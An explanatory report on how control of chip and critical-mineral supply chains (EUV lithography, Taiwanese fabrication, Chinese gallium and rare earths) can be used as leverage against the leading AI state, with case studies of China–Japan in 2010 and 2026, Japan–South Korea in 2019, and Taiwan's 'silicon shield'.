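# Semiconductor and critical-mineral chokepoints as leverage against AI leaders

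## How control of one supply-chain step becomes a threat

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that buyers cannot quickly replace. AI hardware depends on several. Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, which use the most advanced manufacturing process in mass production. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. China produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal that some semiconductors need, and refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strongest permanent magnets.

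The AI leader is the state whose companies have the strongest models and the most computing power. The United States currently holds that position, yet it depends on all of these suppliers. A government that controls one of the steps can threaten to cut off supply to try to stop the leader from taking an action or make it reverse one. China, second in AI, can both make and face such threats. It can refuse minerals to American buyers, and other states can refuse it chips and chipmaking machines.

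Economists trace the modern study of such pressure to Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its economy to gain leverage over its neighbours. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) summarises Hirschman's argument that trade benefits both sides, but not necessarily equally, and that this inequality is a source of power.

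### From refined minerals to the data centre

Smelters turn quartz into silicon metal, and wafer makers turn purified silicon into the thin discs that carry a chip's circuits. Chips also contain tungsten, and some need gallium, which refiners recover as a by-product of processing aluminium ore. Copper, graphite, cobalt and rare earths go into the equipment that powers and cools data centres.

Engineers lay out the chip with specialised design software. A lithography machine then projects light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The factory washes and etches the wafer to leave the pattern in its surface, then repeats the cycle for each layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML makes EUV machines. The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion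 lithography, passes 193-nanometre light through water, and ASML's only competitor in making these machines is Nikon of Japan. The factory usually belongs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The most important foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

An AI accelerator, the processor that trains and runs models, also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside it. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one part. Cloud companies rent out computing power from data centres filled with servers that contain these parts.

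The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put most of this chain on a single scale, Hirschman's index, now known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To compute it, square each supplier's share of the market, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A lone supplier gives 10,000 and ten equal suppliers give 1,000. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

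| Step | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Silicon metal | China, 87% | 7,590 |
| Silicon wafers | five firms, 90% | not available |
| Chip-design software | three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
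| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators | one firm, 86% | not available |
| Cloud infrastructure | three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier AI models | largest firm, 19% | about 1,150 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same value. That number is about seven for cloud infrastructure, between two and three for memory, and barely more than one for gallium. Most of these figures describe 2024 to 2026, but Taiwan's 92% comes from a 2021 report.

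The index measures concentration by country for minerals and by firm for most chip steps. This matters because threats between states depend on where the suppliers are, and the two measures can differ widely. For frontier-model development, Akimitsu found an index near 500 by firm and above 5,000 by country, since almost all the developers are American or Chinese. A high index also doesn't prove that buyers lack alternatives. China refines 79% of the world's cobalt, but cobalt-free batteries made up more than 55% of the electric-vehicle battery market in 2025, up from about 10% in 2020.

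Companies own many of these steps, so a government needs legal power over the company before it has anything to withhold. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman explain how that power arises. Networks of finance, communication and production tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because large operations are cheaper to run and newcomers join where most others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, the chokepoint effect, even though nobody designed the hub as a weapon.

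Besides authority, a state needs domestic institutions that can give the order. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had institutions that could both obtain information and cut countries off. On the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over information, but it had no institution that could order them to cut off a whole country. For chips and minerals, governments usually use export licensing, which requires their approval for each sale abroad and lets them delay or refuse sales without declaring a ban.

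Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers from their argument, because these do not depend on hubs. Gallium is a commodity, but the exception does not cover it because it has only one major supplier.

### Deterrence and compellence

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps an adversary from starting something, from what he called compellence, which makes an adversary do something or undo what it has done. A government that threatens to halt mineral exports if Washington adds new controls on chip sales is trying to deter. If it halts exports until Washington lifts existing controls, it is trying to compel.

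A deterrent threat can sit unused for decades. It can also be far out of proportion to what it protects, because if it works nobody has to carry it out. Compellence usually requires the holder to act first and keep acting until the other side moves, so the holder must be able to withstand the effects of its own action for that long. It also needs a deadline, since the target can otherwise keep delaying, and a demand clear enough to meet. A demand to stop is clear enough as it stands, but a demand to go back also has to specify how far.

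Withholding supplies has some advantages as a way to compel another state. Schelling observed that a cutoff does little harm in its first days, so it seldom provokes a violent reply, and that the target can end the pressure by complying. In his example, from June 1945, French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley, and the threat worked. The conditions were close to ideal because the French had no other supplier and the demand concerned a single, named valley.

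### When the target should give in

Suppose the target would lose C by giving in and L if the input were cut off. If the target puts the chance of a cutoff at q, giving in makes sense when C is smaller than q × L.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, model the case in which the target is certain that the threat will be carried out. The target then complies only if it is better off meeting the demand and keeping its supply than refusing and losing it. The holder can therefore ask for at most the difference between the target's welfare with the input and without it. If a cutoff would cost the United States $50 billion, the threat of one might win a concession that Washington values at $20 billion, but not one that it values at $200 billion. A government that regards its lead in AI as vital to national security will probably not give up that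 lead to avoid a commercial loss, even a painful one, but it might well postpone a new regulation or lower a tariff.

The threat also has to be credible. A seller that stops selling loses revenue and has to look for other buyers, perhaps at a lower price, so the target has reason to doubt that it will follow through. Clayton and colleagues point out that repeated dealings can help, because a state that threatens many others may carry out a costly threat to protect its reputation with the rest. The target also has to believe that compliance will end the pressure, since it gains little by giving in if it expects a second demand as soon as it has met the first. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling treated the assurance that harm will not follow compliance as part of the threat itself.

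A state that controls several inputs can threaten to withhold all of them at once. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes these joint threats as the main source of great-power leverage, and gives the example of suspending a target's access to both the dollar system and semiconductors. A state with one strong chokepoint and little else cannot make such a threat, and may face one in response if it uses its chokepoint.

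This makes the historical record hard to interpret. Clayton and colleagues note that if targets comply with the strongest threats, nobody carries those threats out. The cutoffs that did happen will therefore include many where the threat alone had failed, so simply counting their results would make chokepoints look weaker than they are. It is just as easy to overestimate chokepoints by assuming that threats worked in private, because a successful private threat leaves much the same trace as no threat at all.

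### Lost supply matters more than price

One might expect a supplier with 99% of a market to do its damage by raising the price. For the minerals in AI hardware that is mostly wrong. When an input's price rises by 1%, the cost of the finished product rises by the input's share of that cost:

cost share = (price of the input × quantity per unit of product) ÷ unit cost of the product

If an input makes up 0.1% of a product's cost, quadrupling the input's price raises the product's cost by 0.3%, and a hundredfold increase raises it by 9.9%. These figures assume that the manufacturer uses the same amount per unit, and using less would make the increases smaller. Akimitsu describes gallium as a negligible part of a finished chip's cost, because the chip's value lies in its design and fabrication. But a manufacturer that cannot get gallium cannot make the chip. Electricity is a partial exception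 to the pattern of small cost shares, because it is the largest operating cost of running a model, though hardware still makes up more of the total cost.

The target also benefits when the input is a small share of its buyers' costs. Buyers who can afford fifty times the old price will pay smugglers, middlemen in third countries, recyclers and anyone willing to restart an idle plant. So cutting off a cheap input does serious harm only if almost none is available elsewhere.

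### Why near-total control matters

That condition has a mathematical form. Suppose buyers combine versions of an input from several suppliers into a bundle, and let s be the elasticity of substitution: when one version becomes 1% dearer relative to another, buyers shift the ratio of the quantities they use by s%. In the standard model the cost of the bundle is

P = (a₁p₁^(1−s) + a₂p₂^(1−s) + …)^(1/(1−s))

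where the p's are prices and the a's are fixed weights. Each supplier's share of spending equals its term divided by the whole sum. If suppliers with a combined share w disappear, a fraction 1 − w of the sum remains, and the cost of the bundle rises by the factor

(1 − w)^(−1/(s−1))

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, derive the same expression for the rise in the price of a country's foreign inputs when a dominant state withholds its own. The factor depends heavily on both quantities:

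| Share of supply lost | s = 6 | s = 3 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 44 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 400 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 10 | 10,000 |

With s at 3, going from half the market to 90% roughly doubles the damage, and going from 90% to 99% triples it again. A small alternative supplier therefore removes a large part of the threat. Clayton and colleagues argue that a rival with even 10% of the market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. Their example is Russia, which began building its own payment system and links to Chinese ones after 2014. This helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 hurt less than many expected. The United States is a much larger buyer than Russia, so 10% of world supply would meet a smaller share of its demand.

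The formula has limits that matter for chips and minerals. It holds only when s is greater than 1; at or below 1, losing any single supplier stops production altogether. It describes the medium run, after firms have rearranged their purchases, and assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell more at the old price. The loss to the whole economy also depends on how much the target spends on the input and what it can make at home.

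The assumption about the remaining suppliers fits minerals badly. Purified gallium is the same metal whoever refines it, so s between suppliers is very high and the formula gives a mild loss. But refiners outside China produced only about 1% of the world's primary gallium in 2025 and could not have multiplied their output in a few weeks. The formula leaves out this limit on their capacity. It also fits EUV machines badly, because ASML is the only supplier. That makes w equal to 1, and the formula then puts no upper bound on the loss from doing without ASML.

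Together, the two calculations show how hard it is to use a mineral as a weapon. An input worth 0.1% of a product's cost would have to become about 500 times more expensive to raise that cost by half. The holder would need 99.9996% of supply to do this if s is 3, but only a little over 95% if s is 1.5. The threat therefore depends almost entirely on how easily buyers can switch, and in the first weeks of a cutoff they can hardly switch at all.

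### Stocks and replacement time

The shortage lasts as long as it takes to replace the input, minus the time that stocks cover. If a replacement takes 24 months and manufacturers hold nine months' supply, the shortage lasts 15 months. If they hold 24 months' supply, there is no shortage. The replacement can be another supplier, another material, a new design that needs less of the input, or recycling, and the shortage ends when the first of these is available.

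The time needed to build an alternative supply varies enormously. Akimitsu cites estimates that a new mine takes a decade or more from discovery to first production, and that construction alone takes four to five years even where the deposit is already known. Recovering gallium requires only added equipment at an existing alumina refinery, not a new mine. For most minerals, processing is a bigger obstacle than ore. China holds 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the world's graphite, and it has about 1% of cobalt reserves but does 79% of the refining. Other countries can build processing plants, but a private investor faces an established producer that can cut its prices until the newcomer fails.

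Stocks also change who suffers first. The holder of a chokepoint loses sales as soon as it stops shipping, while the target loses output only when its stocks run out. A cutoff may therefore hurt the holder more than the target in the first months, and a target that can foresee the end of the shortage has little reason to concede. A threat made well in advance gives the target time to build up stocks and find other suppliers, which is one reason to keep a chokepoint in reserve. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, advises governments that hold a chokepoint to treat it as a deterrent and not to use it routinely. Clayton and colleagues' model supports this advice. In the model, a dominant state that binds itself to limited demands gives others less reason to build alternatives, and so keeps more of its power.

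### Three conditions for leverage

Much of this fits into three conditions that Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, drew from interviews with former American and Dutch officials about ASML. A state that trails in AI has real leverage over a leading power only if:

1. it controls an input that the leading power cannot easily substitute;
2. losing the input would cost the leading power more than withholding it would cost the holder;
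3. it can withstand escalation, whether in the same supply chain or in other fields such as finance and security, at least for as long as the dispute requires.

EUV lithography, advanced packaging, leading-edge fabrication and gallium all look hard to replace, at least for a while, because their supply is concentrated. They differ in how much a supplier would lose by cutting off sales. China could interrupt its gallium trade with little harm to its economy, since world production of primary gallium was only about 909 tonnes in 2025. A foundry or chip-equipment maker that stopped serving American customers would lose much of its business.

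The condition that the holder must lose less than the target is probably too strict as a general rule. The economic models don't require it. In them, the target weighs losing the input against what it would lose by complying, and the holder considers whether it would actually carry out the cutoff. A state that believes its survival is at stake may accept a larger loss than it inflicts. The condition seems a fair guide for disputes over export rules and tariffs, where the stakes are smaller.

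The holders differ most in how well they could withstand or match escalation. The United States can respond to the loss of one input by restricting technology, finance, market access or military support, and both Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on it for their defence. China does not rely on it for defence, and can also withhold other goods or close its own large market.

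## Two earlier cutoffs: Japan in 2010 and South Korea in 2019

People debating whether such cutoffs work often cite two disputes in East Asia. In 2010 China reportedly stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. In 2019 Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals that South Korean chip and display makers need. Japan and South Korea each bought more than 90% of at least one input from the country restricting exports, yet neither suffered the industrial collapse that many had feared.

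### The fishing boat and the rare earths

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain, Zhan Qixiong, and on 19 September extended his detention. According to Wang, Cook and Teixeira in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, China put pressure on Japan by halting ministerial exchanges, campaigning against tourism to Japan, detaining four Japanese nationals and excluding Japanese companies from public contracts. From 21 September Japanese companies also reported that their rare earths were no longer leaving Chinese ports.

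Japan released the captain on 25 September. Chinese customs offices cleared some shipments several days later, but delays continued into November. Seaman (2012), in *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*, put the whole stoppage at nearly two months.

The cutoff came close to Schelling's ideal of compellence because China demanded the release of one man, which Japan could grant in a day. But Japan is very unlikely to have given in because of a shortage. It released him only four days after the first shipments were blocked, and at least one big processor, Santoku, had a year's supply of recyclable magnet waste in store. If rare earths influenced the Japanese government at all, they did so through fear of a longer stoppage. Japan also faced the detention of four of its citizens and a diplomatic freeze, and nobody can say how much each pressure contributed to its decision.

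### Whether China ordered an embargo

Chinese officials denied that there was an embargo on rare-earth exports to Japan. On 26 September, the commerce minister, Chen Deming, suggested that Chinese businesses might be holding back shipments out of patriotism. Premier Wen Jiabao said on 8 October that China had not obstructed the trade and would not.

Some scholars also doubt that the embargo happened. The political scientist Iain Johnston found no obvious pattern in Japanese customs data, although an embargo should have reduced arrivals of all rare earths at all ports. Others point out that China had been cutting its export quotas for years before the collision. In July 2010 it announced a 72% cut for the rest of that year, so Japanese buyers were facing scarcity anyway. In March 2026, Ren (2026) still called it disputable whether the embargo had happened.

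The evidence on the other side is stronger, at least for late September. Japan's economy ministry surveyed 152 firms that autumn and got 66 replies. Vekasi (2018), in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*, reports that all 31 respondents that traded in rare earths had met some obstacle: 25% faced new licensing procedures that they could not fulfil, 35% said that Chinese customs had denied their licences, and 45% had goods held up in the customs area. The quotas don't explain the timing, because traders had not expected exporters to use them up before late October. Wang and colleagues add that monthly totals can hide a stoppage of a few weeks and combine cheap, abundant elements with the scarce heavy rare earths. But they accept that the quotas may have contributed to the delays of October and November.

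In *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, the political scientists Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes reply to Johnston that one modest ship, carrying smuggled rare earths as part of its cargo, could cover a substantial fraction of Japan's normal demand because the trade is so small. Steady arrivals are therefore compatible with a leaky embargo. An official in Japan's economy ministry told them that Beijing had issued a central order, which customs houses applied unevenly.

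### The price spike and the trade ruling

Rare earth prices peaked in the summer of 2011, according to Vekasi's price series, long after the captain had gone home. Cerium, a common rare earth used to polish glass, rose from $4.15 to $150.55 a kilogram, a 36-fold increase, according to Human Progress. The two-month stoppage in the autumn of 2010 cannot account for most of that rise. The quotas lasted much longer, and so did the anxiety of buyers who had just learned that China might cut them off.

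Prices then collapsed, although China kept its quotas at about the same level until 2014. The United States had filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Rare Earth Elements*, 2013). In 2014 the WTO rejected China's defence that the quotas protected the environment, and China abolished the quotas at the start of 2015.

Beattie (2015), in *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly*, gives the market at least as much credit as the WTO case. The timing supports him, since most of the price increase had disappeared before the WTO ruled. He also notes that Chinese companies undermined their own government's quotas with the same tricks they used to get around other countries' trade barriers.

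### How Japan adjusted

Smuggling and quota evasion helped first, because they required no new mine or product. Stocks also helped. Gholz and Hughes found no clear evidence that the Japanese government held a rare-earth reserve in 2010, so the stocks belonged to companies. Santoku's stock was waste from grinding magnets into shape, which had not been profitable to recycle at the old prices. During the crisis, Santoku's customers asked it to build up a second year's supply instead of drawing on this stock. That made each customer safer but added to demand when supply was tightest.

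Using rare earths more sparingly did more in the long run. The economy ministry offered subsidies of about 42 billion yen ($513 million) to cut reliance on China by a third. Of the 160 projects that qualified, 65 aimed to use less or find substitutes, 62 to recycle, and only seven to find new suppliers. The other 26 covered trials and the assessment of facilities. Magnet makers such as Hitachi Metals and Shin-Etsu brought out magnets with less dysprosium, the heavy rare earth that lets magnets work at high temperatures. A Japanese industry association reported in 2014 that demand for some rare earths had not recovered even after supply returned to normal.

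New mines took more time and more public money. The New York Times' *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China* values the trade ministry's whole package at a little over $1 billion, and quotes the official who compiled it as saying critics thought it far too large. In 2011 Japan invested $250 million in Lynas, an Australian miner with a processing plant in Malaysia, through the state resources agency JOGMEC and the trading house Sojitz.

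Prices then fell, which ended the crisis but nearly ruined the new suppliers. Molycorp, which had revived the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015. JOGMEC rescued Lynas from collapse, according to Quartz. Private investors who entered the market because of the embargo would probably have lost their investment.

### Did markets defeat the weapon?

Gholz and Hughes chose the episode because it ought to have favoured China. They argue that the cost of a sanction depends on market structure: how much of the supply the sender controls, how much of the demand comes from the target, and how easily the target's users can adjust. China had 97% of the world's basic rare-earth oxide production in 2010, and Japan took more than half of its exports. Japan still avoided most of the damage. They conclude that governments have only a limited ability to impose such costs, and that studies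 that ignore market structure will estimate them wrongly.

Two other works take the argument further. Fadinger and colleagues find that China's restrictions prompted innovation among foreign users of rare earths, and that such a response can be strong enough to leave the targeted industries better off than before. Vekasi asks whether Japan changed suppliers because of the politics or merely because of prices and quotas. She measures how varied a country's imports are with

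D = 1 − (H − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

where H is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the supplying countries' import shares, on a scale from 0 to 1, and N is the number of those countries. D is 0 if everything comes from one country and 1 if all suppliers are equal. Japan's figure was about 0.2 from 2005 to 2009 and later rose to about 0.6. Her statistical model uses monthly trade data from 2005 to 2014 and finds that quotas and prices do not fully account for the change. The United States faced much the same market without having been a target. Its figure also rose between 2010 and 2012, but then fell back to about 0.4. So it seems to have taken an act of coercion, and not just high prices, to make a government pay for lasting alternatives.

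According to *Beyond Aid and Trade*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from 93% in 2009 to 66% in 2025. Solís and Tagami give 85% in 2009 and 58% in 2020. By either estimate, the share fell 27 percentage points over more than a decade, even with a determined Japanese government and generous subsidies. China's own position changed even less, since it still dominates refining.

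These totals also overstate Japan's diversification. Vekasi points out that the customs categories she used don't separate most of the elements, so they can't show whether Japan found other sources of heavy rare earths. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that Japan still gets these almost entirely from China. Many of Japan's imports from Vietnam also began in Chinese mines, so some of the apparent diversification was still Chinese material. In CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*, Baskaran and Schwartz call it misguided to claim that Japan has freed its supply chain from this risk.

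In November 2025 Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's existence and justify a military response. On 6 January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of any civilian good with a military use that might strengthen Japan's forces, and defined such goods broadly enough to include rare earths, gallium and magnets. Unlike in 2010, China announced the measure openly.

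Japan's imports of dysprosium raw material fell to 13 tonnes in the first half of 2026, 82% less than a year earlier, and its yttrium imports fell by 74%, according to *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (Global Times, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper's report of Japanese official statistics. By July, company filings showed signs that the shortage had begun to affect the broader economy, according to *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026). Lynas had agreed in March to reserve 75% of its heavy rare-earth oxide for Japan, but that was not enough to close the gap.

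Gholz and Hughes acknowledge that the 2010 embargo may have failed because China never really committed to it. The events of 2026 suggest they were right about a short, leaky stoppage of all rare earths but too confident about a long one that affects the heavy elements. Even so, Japan has not quickly given in to the long one. In October 2026 China's foreign ministry was still defending the curbs, responding to a report that Japan had asked Washington to help ease them.

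### Japan's chemical controls on South Korea

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the 1940s. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. On 1 July 2019 Japan announced new export procedures for South Korea, which took effect three days later. Exporters of three materials could no longer use a bulk licence that covered many shipments and had to apply for an individual licence each time, according to CISTEC, a Japanese export-control association. Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted destinations, which took effect on 28 August, according to EY (2019).

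Japan justified the controls on security grounds, saying that the two governments had stopped holding proper consultations on export controls and that sensitive materials might end up in the wrong hands. WTO rules contain an exception for security measures, so this was a safer legal defense than the environmental one China had lost with. Few in Seoul believed Japan's explanation, and Kim (2024) treats the controls simply as a response to the court ruling.

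The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan's wartime history* reports South Korea's dependence in the first five months of 2019. The table's last column comes from *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023), which measures how the controls affected trade.

| Material | Main use | Japan's share of Korean imports | Japan's share of world output | Japanese exports to Korea after the controls |
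|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorinated polyimide | display films | 94% | about 90% | no large fall |
| Photoresist | light-sensitive coating on wafers | 92% | about 90% | no large fall |
| Hydrogen fluoride | etching and cleaning wafers | 44% | about 70% | large fall |

South Korea spent only $144 million on all three materials in those five months, far less than the value of the chips and screens it made with them. As with gallium, the danger was losing the supply entirely.

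The last column shows the opposite of what one would expect if Japan had really tried to do damage. Japan could have hurt South Korea most by refusing photoresist, for which there was almost no other supplier. Exports would then have collapsed, and they didn't, so Japan must have kept approving licences. In December 2019 it even relaxed the rule. *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* (Shilov, 2019) reports that exporters could again get a bulk licence covering three years' worth of supply. South Korea never lost the two chemicals it could least replace, so the episode does not prove that a chip industry can survive the loss of its Japanese chemicals, though it is often cited as proof.

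South Korea did lose much of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride, but it coped. It already bought more than half of its imports of the chemical elsewhere before the dispute, and Makioka and Zhang find in a 2024 version of their study that it shifted its sourcing. Korean producers also began to make more of the high-purity grades. Blue Roof Politics, a newsletter sympathetic to the Korean government of the time, claims in *Two Years After Japan's Trade War, South Korea's Material Industry is Thriving* that domestic suppliers easily replaced the Japanese imports. That is fair for hydrogen fluoride, but the trade figures contradict it for photoresist and polyimide.

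Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory makers, had to stop production for lack of any of the three materials. Little else can be learned from output figures for 2019, because there was a global glut of memory chips that year and producers were cutting back anyway.

The controls hurt Japan too. Goodman, Kim and VerWey warned early on in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (2019) that the controls created supply risks for manufacturers in both countries, and Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride lost sales to one of their largest markets. South Korea also found leverage of its own outside the chip industry. Its consumers boycotted Japanese goods, and its government took Japan off its list of trusted destinations and complained to the WTO. The government also announced that it would leave an intelligence-sharing agreement that Washington valued, but suspended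 that decision in November 2019 under American pressure.

The two countries settled the dispute in March 2023, under a new South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol. His government proposed that a Korean foundation funded by Korean companies compensate the victims in place of the Japanese firms. Japan then lifted the controls on the three materials, and South Korea withdrew its WTO complaint. Each country restored the other to its trusted list in the following months.

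Japan nominally got what it wanted, since its companies did not have to pay, but it is hard to credit the export controls with that. Yoon's predecessor, Moon Jae-in, conceded nothing in the almost three years he faced the controls, and used them to rally support for a domestic materials industry. Yoon had campaigned on repairing relations with Tokyo and had his own reasons for doing so, chiefly North Korea. By 2023 the controls were mainly something Japan could give up in return.

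### What the holders gained

China's one clear success was the captain's release, which came before any Japanese factory could have run out of material. That success did not extend to the islands. In September 2012, two years after the embargo, Japan bought several of them from their private owner. China had not imposed another embargo by October, when Seaman was writing. The threat of one evidently did not deter Japan on what it regarded as a question of sovereignty, just as Japan's controls did not make Moon's government set aside a ruling by South Korea's highest court.

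China and Japan also each lost part of their market for small or doubtful gains. China lost sales of light rare earths and Japan lost sales of hydrogen fluoride, the materials buyers could most easily do without. They kept their hold on heavy rare earths and photoresist, respectively. A failed cutoff can therefore reduce a country's share of the trade but leave it in control of the inputs whose loss would do the most harm. The target may see the smaller share and believe it is safer than it is.

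## Taiwan's chip industry as protection against invasion

In both of those disputes, a government chose to withhold something and then had to accept the harm to itself. An invasion of Taiwan, by contrast, would stop the island's chip factories whatever anyone in Taipei ordered, so Taiwan need not persuade China that it would carry out a threat that hurts itself. The belief that this prospect protects the island is usually called the "silicon shield."

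### Two claims under one name

In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, the journalist Craig Addison (2000) argued that China would think hard before attacking Taiwan, then the world's third-largest producer of computer hardware, because an attack would break the supply chain on which the world's computer industry depended. He also argued that the United States would very probably defend Taiwan to protect its own supply, much as, in his view, it had fought Iraq in 1991 for Kuwait's oil. The following May, in the Taipei Times (2001), he called American intervention "certain". He expected the heads of companies such as Dell, which had bought $4.5 billion of computer parts from Taiwan the year before, to press President George W. Bush to act.

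Kuwait fits the second claim, since outsiders rescued a valuable supplier. But its oil did not deter Iraq from invading, because Saddam Hussein expected the West to stay out and the oil was one of the things he wanted.

The meaning of the first claim later changed. In 2000, Addison wrote about damage to American, European and Japanese companies and said little about China's own need for chips. Asia Times distinguishes this from a newer version, in which China holds back because its own economy would lose access to semiconductors, and it gets about a third of them from Taiwan. Andy Grove of Intel compared the situation to mutually assured destruction, according to the Taipei Times (2009). TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, made a similar argument in an interview reported by the Taipei Times (2022). He said an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" and cause economic turmoil on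 both sides of the strait, so TSMC's importance to China was a deterrent rather than a danger.

President Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2021 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Her successor, Lai Ching-te, made a softer case at a trade show in September 2026, where he presented Taiwan as a stable supplier that keeps its promises and offered to work with other countries to spread the risk (Taipei Times, *Taiwan's chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says*, 2026). That offer is in tension with the idea of a shield, because buyers with other sources have less reason to protect Taiwan.

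### What a war or blockade would cost

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated how much several scenarios would reduce output in their first year. The table lists these estimates and the likelihoods Bloomberg assigned, as Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* reports them.

| Scenario | World | China | United States | Taiwan | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
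| Invasion and US-China war | 9.6% | 11% | 6.6% | 40% | low |
| Year-long blockade | 5.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 12.5% | very low |
| Heightened tension | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | not available | medium |

A war would cost $10.6 trillion and a blockade, by the same measure, about $5.9 trillion. Some bystanders would lose a larger share of their output than either great power. In a war, South Korea's output would fall by 23% and Japan's by 14.7%.

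These figures depend largely on assumptions about chips. Without Taiwan, the world loses 62% of its capacity to make the most advanced logic chips (which process data rather than store it) and 31% of its capacity for less advanced ones. Those shares are for 2024, which helps explain why the 62% is so far below the 92% in the 2021 report cited earlier. Bloomberg Economics then assumes that output in industries that use chips falls in step with chip supply, because one missing part can stop a production line. In a blockade, output of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60%, and output of cars and household electronics by 30%.

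In a war, China also stops exporting its own chips, which removes another 32% of the world's capacity for older types. Output outside China then falls by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in the other industries. Trade between the United States and China stops, while America's allies and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods. Financial markets suffer a shock about as large as the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

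Some of these choices probably make the estimates too high. Bloomberg Economics assumes both crises last a year so that it can compare them, although it thinks a war of a few months is plausible and expects a real blockade to end much sooner than a year. Stockpiles would also reduce the losses, and manufacturers could save scarce chips for their most valuable products. But the estimates leave out Chinese bans on minerals and magnets, and they may understate a collapse in AI investment. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, a war would cost more than 15% of world output.

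Other estimates vary widely. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone "Win" a Taiwan Conflict?* cites Rhodium Group's conservative estimate that a year-long blockade would cost about $1.6 trillion. That figure covers only the industries that use the chips, whereas Bloomberg Economics also counts the effects on those industries' suppliers, on trade and on financial markets. The Duke Center for International Development modelled several levels of escalation and found that the damage could exceed that of both the 2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

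Bloomberg Economics' blockade estimate is more useful for assessing the silicon shield than its war estimate, because it attributes most of the loss in a blockade to chips. In the blockade estimate, China loses 8.9% of its output, almost three times the share the United States loses. That figure is probably too high if Bloomberg Economics applied the same percentage cuts to Chinese factories as to everyone else's, because China makes about a third of the world's older chips itself.

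### Whether the loss would change Beijing's decision

A loss can be huge and still make no difference to a decision. Suppose Beijing values control of Taiwan at V and puts its chance of winning at p. Let L be what it would lose by going without Taiwan's chips, and K everything else a war would cost it. Attacking is then worthwhile if

pV − K − L > 0

Chips prevent an attack only when China's expected net gain from attacking, before counting the loss of the chips (pV − K), is positive but smaller than that loss (L). If the gain is negative, China wouldn't attack even if the chips were not at risk. If it is larger than L, China attacks despite losing the chips.

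China currently seems to be in the first position. Bloomberg Economics thinks China's leaders probably still see an all-out attack as too risky, because American intervention could deny them victory and a failed invasion would be a catastrophe for a Communist Party that has staked its legitimacy on unification. If so, p is too low and K too high for an attack, and chips add little. But China's forces are improving, so p is rising. Chips would begin to matter if the other factors came to favour an attack, unless they favoured it strongly enough to outweigh the chips.

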